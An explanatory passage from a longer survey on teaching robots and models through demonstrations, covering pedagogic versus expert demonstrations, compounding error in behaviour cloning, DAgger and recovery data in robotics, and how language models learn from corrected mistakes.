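In the simplest version of the game, the human acts once while the robot watches, and then the robot acts once alone. Suppose they make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

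An expert who thinks only about the first round makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. Making one of each is among the best choices only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are worth 1.

Suppose the robot expects this behaviour. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. It can't narrow θ down further, so it does best to act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. This is worth 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of either item.

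A human who knows how the robot will respond can add up both rounds:

- Two paperclips lead to a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.
- Two staples lead to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is.

One of each is therefore best when 51 is at least 92θ and also at least 92(1 − θ), which means that

41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.446 ≤ θ ≤ 0.554.

If θ is 0.49, for example, the human slightly prefers staples, and the three options work out as follows.

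| Human makes | Robot then makes | Human's round | Robot's round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 0.98 | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The human gives up 0.02 in the first round by making one of each, and gains 4.1 in the second. The robot has no reason to change its behaviour if it finds out what the human is doing. One of each now means that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but the average is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still the robot's best choice.

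Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a robot that expects one. The example doesn't show that expert demonstrations are usually inferior. If the robot couldn't make 50 of each item, it would only need to know which one the human prefers. An expert demonstration already shows that, so the human would gain nothing by acting differently. Even in the original game, the human departs from expert behaviour for only about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. Averaged over all possible values, this raises the total by about 0.27, from 69.

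### Showing both places

The gain can be more consistent when the robot has more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which the human steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random cell and moves by itself. As in the earlier methods, the robot must infer the weights of known features, but here each feature is strongest at one point on the map and fades with distance.

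Working out the perfect lesson would take too long here, so the researchers used an approximation. It picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the amount of each feature along the path, and φ(θ) is the amount the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the weights θ. The left-hand term is the reward for the path itself. The other term is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading impression, and η sets how much this matters.

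In one example, the map had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was but little else. The instructive path visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the whole map was much more accurate.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 500 random reward settings, using maps with 3 features and with 10. After seeing instructive paths, the robot lost less reward when it acted alone, and its estimate was also better on two other measures. On those two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because a single path can't convey ten weights well. All three measures cover only the robot's half of the game, so they don't subtract the reward the human gave up while teaching. The experiment therefore shows that the instructive paths taught more, but not whether the improvement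 was worth the reward the human gave up.

The benefit also depended on how competent the robot expected the human to be. A robot learns nothing from any path if it expects random behaviour, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between rewards that make the same path optimal. The robot did best when it expected the human to be good but imperfect, because it could then learn from small differences between paths.

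### What people do when they show

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would depart from expert behaviour to teach. The colour experiment by Ho and colleagues supports this only in part, because people lost no points by taking instructive detours.

Another of their experiments has the same limitation. Its 59 participants moved through a grid with three possible goals, and all of them knew which goal was the right one. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and the others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one way of approaching made it clearer that the player wasn't heading for another goal. Participants whose bonus depended on a partner approached that way in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the rest. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, although the researchers'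 model of teaching predicted no difference there. An up-then-right path can be just as short as a right-then-up path, so participants didn't necessarily have to take a longer path to be clear.

In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) made teaching riskier. Their 80 participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step and 10 points for landing on a red tile. Each round had either strong green tiles, which made the player jump over the next tile three times in four, or weak ones, which did so one time in four. All participants knew which kind they had. About half also had to show a partner which kind it was, and won or lost 50 points depending on whether the partner guessed correctly.

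Jumping toward a red tile is a good way to show that the green tiles are strong, because hardly anyone would try it with weak ones. With strong tiles, the player lands on red one time in four, for an average loss of 2.5 points. A correct guess is worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so the jump makes up for this loss if it raises the chance of a correct guess by at least 2.5 percentage points.

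People who were showing jumped more often, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. A model in which the teacher expects the partner to think about the teacher's intentions predicted the risky jumps. If the partner could learn only by counting how often jumps worked, a teacher could jump in safe places instead. This experiment is better evidence than the colour experiment that people will risk losing points to teach.

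Other participants then watched the recordings. Watching someone who was showing the task raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5 in the colour task and more than doubled them in the jumping task. Telling observers that the player was trying to teach them had less effect, raising the odds by a factor of 1.14 in the colour task and making no detectable difference in the jumping task.

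### Leading a dog away from home

A teacher that gives rewards instead of demonstrations may have to make the learner act badly for a while. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this with simulated dogs in a garden of four tiles.

```
[ 1 ]  [ 2 ]  [ 3 ]  [ 4: dog starts ]  [ door ]
```

The dog has to learn to go right from every tile, but it starts on tile 4, one step from the door, and returns there whenever it goes through. If the teacher praises it for going through the door, it will keep doing so and rarely visit the other tiles. So the teacher has to reward the dog for going left, or punish it for going right, until it reaches tile 1. The teacher can then train it to go right from each tile, undoing the earlier training along the way. The NavTeach method described earlier follows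 a similar plan.

The dogs were Q-learners or simpler, related algorithms. They chose a random direction in 10 per cent of steps, and the game showed a squirrel as the reason. Participants gave feedback between −1 and 1 after each step and had up to 40 steps per dog. The best strategy the researchers computed takes 11 steps on average. They also proved that a teacher who knows exactly how each dog learns can train all the types equally fast.

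In an analysis of 749 people and 2,044 dogs, people found some dogs much easier to train than others. The highest success rate was 51 per cent, with dogs that considered only the immediate reward (a discount factor of 0). With a discount factor of 0.9, the rate fell to 22 to 25 per cent. Successful lessons took 21 to 25 steps on average. Seeing in advance how feedback would change the dog's preferences shortened the lessons slightly but didn't raise the success rate.

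Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to respond to feedback quickly and predictably. A dog that also counts future rewards is harder to predict because its estimate for one tile depends on what it has learned about the next. People adapted their feedback to the dog's progress. When the researchers shuffled each person's feedback for the same tile and action, none of the simulated dogs learned the task.

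The comparison with the best strategy is a little unfair to the participants. The researchers excluded 203 dogs that people had trained in fewer than 11 steps, because they thought this was probably luck or a misunderstanding. But 11 steps is the best teacher's average, so it would sometimes finish sooner too. The exclusions therefore make people look slower and less successful than they were. The study also had no dogs that started on tile 1, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from having to lead the dog away from home.

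### When the learner misreads the lesson

Acting worse in order to teach can also mislead the learner, which may treat the lesson as an ordinary attempt at the task. A behaviour cloner copies a detour along with everything else. If the teacher returns to a tile and leaves it in another direction, the cloner gets two conflicting actions for the same state. A learner doing inverse reinforcement learning may misinterpret the detour, as it would the step off the cliff.

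A learner can also make the opposite mistake and see a lesson where there is none. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, given that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to use either, but a person who wants to teach the robot always walks on the grass.

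Suppose a robot starts out undecided about whether grass is allowed, and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that the person is just going somewhere, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A robot that expects a lesson lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching, ruling out grass is far too strong a conclusion.

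Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is at least as costly as taking a lesson literally, in any game where human and robot share the reward. Their ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. A teaching human with a robot that expects teaching.
2. A teaching human with a literal robot.
3. A human who is just doing the task, with a literal robot.
4. A human who is just doing the task, with a robot that expects teaching.

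Neighbouring pairs can also tie. The proof compares each pair with the next. Pair 1 does at least as well as pair 2 because the robot that expects teaching is the best partner for a human who teaches. Pair 2 does at least as well as pair 3 because the teaching human chooses actions to suit the literal robot. Pair 3 does at least as well as pair 4 because the literal robot is the best partner for a human who is just doing the task.

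This partly answers the worry about detours, because a literal robot loses nothing overall when a human teaches it well. But the proof assumes that the human knows how the robot learns, and it doesn't cover the case where the human takes a detour to reveal a goal and the robot simply copies actions.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the paths people had taken in the colour experiment. Each robot had to pick the true reward from eight possibilities. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. This was surprising because the robot that expected teaching had done better in simulations with idealised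 teachers.

Part of the reason is that people don't all teach as the model assumes. The model of teaching fitted better than the model of simply doing the task for only 70 per cent of the people who were showing it. When the researchers simulated such a mixed group, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent accuracy, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. But 90 per cent would still have been better than the literal robot's score, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

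Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, three people have goal A, of whom two take path 1 and one takes path 2. Six people have goal B, of whom two take path 2 and four take path 3.

An accurate model gives path 2 a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so a robot that considers A and B equally likely can't tell which goal a person has when it sees them take path 2. A model that wrongly gives path 2 a probability of 2/3 under goal B makes the robot favour B, which is right for two of the three people who took that path. But this model helps only because the robot wrongly assumes that the goals are equally likely. B is twice as common as A, and a robot that knows this makes better inferences with the accurate model. The failure in the experiment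 is therefore more convincing than this example.

Human observers seem to cope better with this uncertainty. In Ho and colleagues' colour task, some observers believed they were watching a lesson when the player had only been doing the task. The researchers found no sign that this harmed them, since expecting a lesson helped slightly, and by about the same amount, whether the player had been teaching or only doing the task.

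A learner who expects a lesson can also see the point of an action that would otherwise look like noise. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2012 study in which children watched an adult tidy up and put a magnetic block on some paperclips. Four-year-olds later explored similar blocks more if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had silently placed the block there or seemed to drop it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

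A robot could also try to work out whether someone is teaching it. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a tutor picks coloured balls, most of which are purple. If it picks purple less often than expected five times in a row, the learner concludes that it is being taught and that purple balls don't matter. This rule is simple, but it could mistake an ordinary dislike of purple for a lesson. Ho and colleagues modelled an observer that estimates both the reward and the chance that the player is teaching. The observer rated the paths of people who were showing the task as more likely to be lessons, and it learned more from those paths.

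Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, found a way for a teacher to make its goal clearer without acting worse. They used a simulated robot arm that arranges three blocks. If the red and green blocks are already together and the teacher moves the blue one next to them, the learner can't tell whether the goal was to put blue beside red, blue beside green or all three together. To show that blue belongs with green, the teacher can move the green block to the blue one instead.

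The researchers trained one teacher only to reach its goals. They gave a second teacher an extra reward whenever it reached its goal and could also work out that goal from its own moves. In 500 situations where two goals were easy to confuse, the first teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the second. Because the second teacher could earn the extra reward only by succeeding at the task, it learned to choose among successful solutions and had no reason to fail on purpose.

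Some learners earned the same kind of extra reward for their own moves. This made them better at recognising other agents' goals, without assuming anything about whether those agents were teaching. The table shows how often each learner identified the teacher's goal and how often it could reach the goals itself, after training with 100 demonstrations per goal. The last two columns give the product of these rates for 100 and 1,000 demonstrations.

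| Teacher | Learner | Goal identified | Goal reached | Combined, 100 | Combined, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Clearer | Ordinary | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary | Clearer | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Clearer | Clearer | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, improving the learner helped more than improving the teacher, but the clearer teacher helped both kinds of learner. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, all the differences were much smaller. After each demonstration, the teacher told the learner whether it had guessed the goal correctly, and the learner discarded the demonstration if the guess was wrong. A robot watching people may not get this feedback, which protected the learners from training on demonstrations they had misread.

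Teachers can also prevent misunderstandings by telling learners that a demonstration is wrong. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested this with people learning to predict a robot's routes. All 39 participants first saw correct runs and then answered practice questions. In these questions, one group saw a wrong route, based on earlier learners' most common mistake, and had to explain and correct it. Another group predicted the route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only predicted the route.

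The groups didn't differ significantly in a test straight afterwards or in another a day or so later, which 30 people took. Narayan suggests that the wrong routes may have confused people by contradicting what they believed. Narayan also argues that wrong examples and explanations help people remember, because both of those groups improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse. But these differences could easily be due to chance, and groups of about a dozen people are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

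Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers in writing, 15 reasoned mainly about the costs and rewards behind the robot's choices, and only 2 relied mainly on imitating earlier runs. People who reason about costs and rewards are less likely than a behaviour cloner to copy a detour just because a teacher took it.

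## What should a learner that copies actions see besides flawless runs?

Showing a behaviour cloner only flawless runs gives it no detours to copy, but leaves it unprepared for its own mistakes. No copy is exact, so sooner or later the cloner makes a small mistake and ends up in a state the expert never showed. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it even further from anything it has seen.

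In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) traced this problem to ordinary machine learning's assumption that test examples come from the same source as training examples. This assumption fails in imitation because a policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next. Researchers call the result compounding error.

### How quickly mistakes add up

Suppose a program has to write 0 1 0 1 and so on for 100 steps. At each step it reads the last digit and writes the other one, but 1 per cent of the time it slips and repeats the digit. It slips once per run on average, but after a slip every digit is wrong until it slips again. A formula in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an average of 28.7 wrong digits per run. For a run of 10 steps the average is only 0.52,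 so a run ten times as long produces about 55 times as many errors. A language model that continues its own text can have the same problem.

The classical bound covers any task in which each step costs between 0 and 1:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, π* is the expert's policy and π is the copy. ε is the copy's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert, measured only in states the expert visits. The expert need not be optimal.

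One factor of T arises because a copy with error ε per step can make an average of Tε mistakes per run, and the other because a single mistake can affect all T steps. Suppose a copy differs from the expert in 0.1 per cent of steps in a 100-step task. If all its mistakes fall on the first step, it gets that step wrong in 10 per cent of runs. If it then loses 1 point at every step of those runs, its average loss is 10 points per run, which equals T²ε. With 200 steps and the same ε, the average loss is 40 points.

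This is the worst case, and many mistakes are easier to repair. Ross and colleagues proved a better bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On the cliff board, an unnecessary step up loses 2 points, but stepping down above the last cliff cell loses 111. In this bound, however, ε is the copy's error in the states it reaches itself. Training on flawless runs may leave that error high even when every mistake is easy to repair.

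Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner can often avoid losses that grow with the square of the task's length, even if it sees only flawless runs. The reasoning is simplest when the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner has 1,000 candidate policies, including the expert's. The learner watches 1,000 complete runs and discards every candidate that disagrees with the expert at any step. A candidate that would depart from the expert in a fraction p of runs remains with probability (1 − p)^1000. With at least 95 per cent probability, every remaining candidate therefore departs from the expert in less than 1 per cent of runs. Even if each departure ruins the run, the learner then loses less than 1 point on average in a 100-step task worth up to 100 points, and less than 2 points in a 200-step task worth up to 200.

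The two results are compatible because the classical bound takes the error per step as given. The copy that goes wrong on the first step of 10 per cent of runs has a low error per step, but 50 complete runs would have a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing its mistake.

The newer result requires the learner to use one policy for the whole task. If it has to learn a separate rule for each time step, the dependence on the square of the task's length returns. That dependence can also be unavoidable when the expert acts with some randomness, unless mistakes are easy to repair. Foster and colleagues mainly study learners that can represent the expert's policy exactly, which a robot can't do if the operator sees something its cameras miss. In their tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the copy's loss as a share of the total reward didn't grow with the length of the task. They still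 expect interacting with an expert to help in practice, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

### Who determines the extra states?

The most direct remedy is for the teacher to stage an error and then show how to recover from it. A driving instructor could start a lesson with the car half out of its lane. Dean Pomerleau did something similar when training ALVINN, an early self-driving system he developed. He altered the camera images by computer so that the car seemed to have drifted, and paired them with steering that would correct the drift.

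Another remedy, a 2017 method called DART, adds random noise to the expert's controls during the demonstration, so the expert has to keep correcting small deviations. The learner copies the actions the expert intended, without the noise. The noise can be dangerous where a small deviation does great harm. On the cliff board, replacing 10 per cent of the expert's moves with random ones would send the expert over the edge in more than a fifth of runs.

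DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lets the learner's own policy determine the states. Ross and colleagues introduced it with this procedure:

```
1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy.
2. Run the current policy and record every state it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of these states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, and train
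   a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best
   in a separate test.
```

In the slippery version of the cliff game, for example, the first policy might slide into row 1 and wander. The expert labels each cell it reaches, and the next policy learns the way back. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor policy wastes time in states that a better one will never reach. Ross and colleagues report that letting the learned policy take every action after the first round often works best.

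After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy in the series has a cost that exceeds the expert's by no more than about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. Each new policy fits everything collected so far, so on average the policies can't keep doing much worse than that best one. If u is 2, T is 100 and ε is 0.01, uTε is 2, while the classical bound is 100. The guarantee requires a well-behaved measure of error, and it is no better than the classical bound if a single mistake can ruin the task.

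Labelling states one by one is awkward for people, so a later version called HG-DAgger has a human operator take control when the robot gets into trouble. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What determines the extra states | What the learner copies |
|---|---|---|
| Staged errors or altered images | The teacher | The correction |
| Noise | Chance, at a strength the designer sets | The expert's intended actions |
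| DAgger | The learner's policy | The expert's labels |
| Takeover | The learner's policy, then the operator | The operator's actions |

Only staged errors and altered images let a teacher fully choose the states the learner sees. In DAgger, the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches, and the teacher supplies the action to take in each. An operator who takes over has some choice, such as when to step in and where to move the robot.

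### Recoveries staged by people

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how policies handled staged errors in four tabletop tasks: putting a brush in a tube, sweeping up rubbish, fitting a disk into a groove and stacking cubes. They ran each policy 20 times per task from a normal start and 20 times from a staged failure, such as a disk lying crooked beside its groove. The robot could not return to its initial position to start again. Some of the training recordings showed people doing the tasks with their own hands.

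| Recordings per task, besides 50 robot successes | Successes from normal starts | Successes from failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 300 human successes | 36 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| 300 human recoveries | 34 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| 50 robot recoveries | 45 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human successes | 51 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries | 57 of 80 | 57 of 80 |
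| The same recordings, full method | 64 of 80 | 68 of 80 |

Policies trained only on successes never recovered from failures. When both kinds of recovery were added to the training data, policies recovered from failures 71.2 per cent of the time, and the full method raised this to 85.0 per cent.

The rise from 0 to 71.2 per cent overstates the value of recoveries, because the better policy also had more data, with 400 recordings per task instead of 50. When 300 human successes replace the 300 human recoveries, the result falls only from 57 to 52 of 80, which could easily be chance. The evidence for the robot's own recoveries is stronger. Fifty of them raised the result from 0 to 42, while 300 human successes on their own added nothing. No policy was trained on 100 robot successes, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

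The last two rows of the table use identical recordings, so the gain from 57 to 68 comes from the method. A gripper can't copy a hand's movements exactly, so the full method uses the human recordings to learn how much correction remains at each moment, and the robot recordings to learn the direction and the grip. The policy also estimates whether it needs to recover, and ignores the correction signal when it doesn't. With the signal always on, success from normal starts fell from 80 to 70 per cent. Ge and colleagues trained each version only once, and a difference of 11 successes in 80 is near the limit of what chance could produce.

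Human recoveries are also faster to record. An operator could record about 517 of them per hour, compared with 49 on the robot, so 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones take about as long as 80 robot recoveries. With that mixture, the full method succeeded from 68 of 80 failures, while a policy with only the 80 robot recoveries succeeded from 48. Shifting the mixture to 20 robot recoveries and 600 human ones reduced the full method's result to 60.

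### Recoveries made in simulation

A simulator can stage errors without human labour. *ARSTAG* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated scene from one photograph and has a program demonstrate the task. In some demonstrations, the system pushes the arm off course or makes the gripper miss the object. The program then plans a new route from the resulting state, and the system keeps the demonstration only if it succeeds.

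Li and colleagues trained two policies to pick up a screw, one with these disturbances in its data and one without, using the same training budget. Each succeeded in 82.5 per cent of 40 undisturbed simulated trials. After a forced miss that also moved the screw, the policy trained with disturbances succeeded in 75 per cent of trials and the policy trained without them in 40 per cent. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second policy's data also lacked random delays in the robot's controls, and this difference may explain part of the gap.

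The policy without disturbances sometimes recovered, although Ge and colleagues' success-only policies never did. This may be because a screw that the gripper has missed still lies on the table, much as it did at the start, so the policy treats the situation as a new attempt. A disk stuck beside its groove, however, looks unlike anything in an ordinary run.

Simulation can also produce far more recoveries than a learner needs. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single demonstration of a two-armed task and simulates many variations. It favours successful runs that stray far enough from the demonstration to be instructive but not so far that recovery becomes unlikely, and it discards near-duplicates. In the hardest task, tipping a large box over, success rose from 38 to 93 per cent in simulation and from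 35 to 82 per cent on a real robot.

The comparison policy was trained on copies of the original demonstration that were only moved to new positions. This method often produces poor data for such a fast movement, because touching the box slightly too late can spoil the run. The improvement therefore doesn't come from recoveries alone. Dai and colleagues also found that without the step that discards near-duplicates, policies did worse on all four tasks and adding more runs didn't reliably help. This fits the earlier distinction between rare and informative states.

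### Recoveries from the learner's own trouble

Ordinary robot recordings contain few recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (*RaC*, 2025) checked 1 per cent of DROID, a widely used collection, and found a recovery in only 3.68 per cent of those recordings. Their method trains a policy on full demonstrations, then has an operator watch it work. When the robot seems about to fail, the operator takes over, moves it back to a familiar position and completes the current part of the task. The recording ends there, because what follows would start from states that the robot didn't reach by itself.

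Moving back undoes progress, so these operators deliberately act worse than they could. Hu and colleagues argue that moving back is easier to learn than rescuing a bad attempt, because the robot can return to any of many earlier positions, whereas finishing the task usually requires a precise result. Once the robot can move back, it can try again. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the robot will succeed within three attempts 87.5 per cent of the time.

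After 5 hours of recordings, the robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. Another laboratory had reached 75 per cent with 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours if each took a minute. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the robots and policies differed as well as the data. Hu and colleagues' own comparison is better controlled. With the same number of human-recorded frames, their method did better than full demonstrations, which needed at least twice as many frames to match it. It also did better than HG-DAgger on all three real tasks. However, the new method had extra data in the comparison with full demonstrations, because it also trained on the robot's own complete successes, which didn't count toward the limit.

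Hu and colleagues also report that policies which recovered more often during tests succeeded more often. This doesn't show that the recoveries caused the success, because the policies from later rounds had learned from more data of every kind.

*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026) replaced the human operator with AI models. One model examines the learner's failed runs in simulation and picks a moment when a correction would still help. Another model, the teacher, controls the robot from there, and then the learner takes over. If the learner makes no progress, the simulation returns to where the teacher stopped and the teacher demonstrates a little more, so the lesson is only as long as this learner needs.

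Zhang compared the result with further training on the original demonstrations alone. Both versions started from the same policy and received the same number of training updates.

| Test | Before | More training on original data | More training with recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten household tasks | 77 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Moving a can | 91 of 130 | 102 of 130 | 112 of 130 |

Adding recoveries to the training data turned 18 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures on the household tasks (p = 0.0755). On the can task, the numbers were 16 and 6 (p ≈ 0.05). Both results favour recoveries, but neither is conclusive. In both tests, the amount of training data differed with and without recoveries. Recoveries made up only about 1.5 per cent of the training targets for the household tasks, so quantity can hardly explain that gain. On the can task, recoveries increased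 the number of examples by 45 per cent, and they came from an earlier version of the method.

### Whose failures, and which actions?

Hu and colleagues decided against staged failures because the errors people invent may differ from those a policy makes. None of these robot experiments compares staged failures with a policy's own under the same conditions. Ge and colleagues trained and tested on staged failures from the same families, so the recovery scores don't show how the robot would handle a different kind of mistake. The results from normal starts partly answer this concern, because no failures were staged there and success still rose from 30 of 80 to 45 with the robot recoveries and to 64 with the full method.

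A policy's mistakes change as it learns, so a fixed set of staged failures can go out of date. KataGo had this problem when its developers added ring positions to its training data by hand and the attacker found new variants. Hu and colleagues' method and DAgger both avoid this by collecting new states in every round, but they have to let an imperfect policy act. That is more dangerous when the policy is driving a car than when it is handling a shirt.

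Whatever produces the failure, the learner mustn't copy the actions that led to it. Suppose a teacher on the cliff board wants to show the way back from row 1, so it steps up from row 2 and then down again. A cloner that copies both moves may go up and down forever. It should see only the step down. When game trainers make random mistakes, as Hoyle's do, a learner that imitates its opponents may copy those mistakes too.

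The robot methods make this separation in different ways. Ge and colleagues start each recovery recording after the failure. Li and colleagues leave the forced error out of the training data. Hu and colleagues discard the robot's own actions from any run in which the operator stepped in.

A teacher can also make mistakes during the recovery, so cutting out the original error isn't always enough. Zhang has a model grade every action by whether it helped in the state where the teacher took it. Backing away after a clumsy approach can get a good grade even though the approach doesn't. For the household tasks, the learner trained on only 2,095 of the 3,974 actions in the teacher's accepted recoveries.

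## Do language models learn more from flawless examples or from corrected mistakes?

Training a language model on written examples is also behaviour cloning. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is all the text so far, including the question, and the action is the next token. At each point in an example, the model learns to predict the token that follows, so it learns to copy the writer's actions.

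Suppose a language model learns from flawless examples, such as one that works out 17 × 6 as "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102". If the model then writes "7 × 6 = 48", it is in a state that no flawless solution contains. It may well compound the error by adding 60 and 48 to get 108, because each step in the examples it has seen builds on the one before. Only an example that contains a mistake can show the model how to go back and correct one, but a model trained to copy the whole example also learns to make the mistake.

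### An expert corrects a novice

Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) measured both effects in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on written routes across a 20-by-20 grid. Each grid had one to four rectangular patches of penalty cells. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, entering a penalty cell lost 20, and any other step lost 1.

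Every training sequence gave a start, a goal and a route between them. In the expert-only data, the route was the best one. In the interaction data, a novice set off first, knowing the goal but ignoring the penalized cells. Once the novice had spent two moves in a row in penalized cells, an expert took over and followed the best route to the goal. If the novice's route happened to avoid those cells, the expert never stepped in.

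For each of ten grids, Yu and colleagues trained one model on 100,000 expert-only sequences and another on 100,000 interaction sequences. No route in either training set started or ended in a costly cell. They then tested the models on three sets of 320 new trials.

| Trial | What the model faces | Expert-only model | Interaction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The novice's route would miss the costly cells | Generally did well | Generally did well |
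| Hazardous | The novice's route would cross costly cells | Generally avoided them | Reached the goal but didn't avoid them |
| Recovery | The start is a costly cell | Failed to write a valid route | Wrote the best route in some trials and a valid one in more |

The design makes the expert-only models' failure in the recovery trials less surprising. Each cell has its own token, and the expert avoids costly cells, so these models had little chance to learn which cells are next to the costly ones. A language model that makes an arithmetic mistake is still processing familiar tokens and may recover more easily. The interaction models also had an advantage, because every corrected sequence ended with an expert's route from a costly cell to the goal. The trials only required them to produce such a route at the beginning of a sequence instead of in the middle.

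In the hazardous trials, the interaction models learned to walk into the penalized cells as well as out of them, because every training route began with the novice's moves and nothing in the sequence identified those moves as mistakes.

Some safety training also uses recovery examples, starting a model partway into a harmful reply and training it to stop and refuse.

### Marking who is acting

Yu and colleagues then put a "novice" token before the novice's moves and an "expert" token before the expert's, and mixed some expert-only sequences into the interaction data. In the test, they included the expert token in the prompt. With only 500 expert-only sequences among 100,000, the models wrote the expert's exact route in 30 per cent of hazardous trials on average. Models trained without the markers almost never did, and their success rate was proportional to the share of expert-only sequences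 in their training data.

The markers probably help because the model can learn from the corrections how an expert moves, and then move that way from the start. Yu and colleagues found further support for this when they kept the markers but replaced the interaction sequences with ones in which the novice carried on uncorrected. When expert-only sequences made up 5 per cent of the data or less, models trained on corrections did better in the hazardous trials. With more expert-only sequences, the corrections made no difference. Corrected sequences are about 6 per cent longer, but their advantage remained when both datasets had the same number of tokens.

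So the corrections helped teach the model to avoid penalized cells, although they only showed how to leave one. However, a model that had seen the markers in every training sequence failed completely when the prompt had none. Removing some markers from the training data fixed this, but without the expert token in the prompt, the success rate was again only proportional to the share of expert-only sequences. Yu and colleagues compare their data to online forums where experienced programmers correct beginners, but they haven't tested the method on ordinary language.

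### Searching in writing

A model can also learn to correct itself from records of one solver trying, failing and going back. Researchers have studied this with Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into a target. With the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 29, the two kinds of training example might look like this.

```
Solution only          Search
5 × 7 = 35             5 + 7 = 12
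2 × 3 = 6              12 × 3 = 36
35 − 6 = 29            36 − 2 = 34    not 29, go back
                       (more attempts)
                       5 × 7 = 35
                       2 × 3 = 6
                       35 − 6 = 29    target reached
```

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained one model on 500,000 solutions and another on 500,000 searches by simple programs. Only about 57 per cent of the searches reached the target. The search model solved 51.3 per cent of new problems and the solution-only model 25.7 per cent, although the search model was trained on far fewer correct answers. After further training that rewarded correct answers, search models also solved 36 per cent of problems that the original programs had failed to solve.

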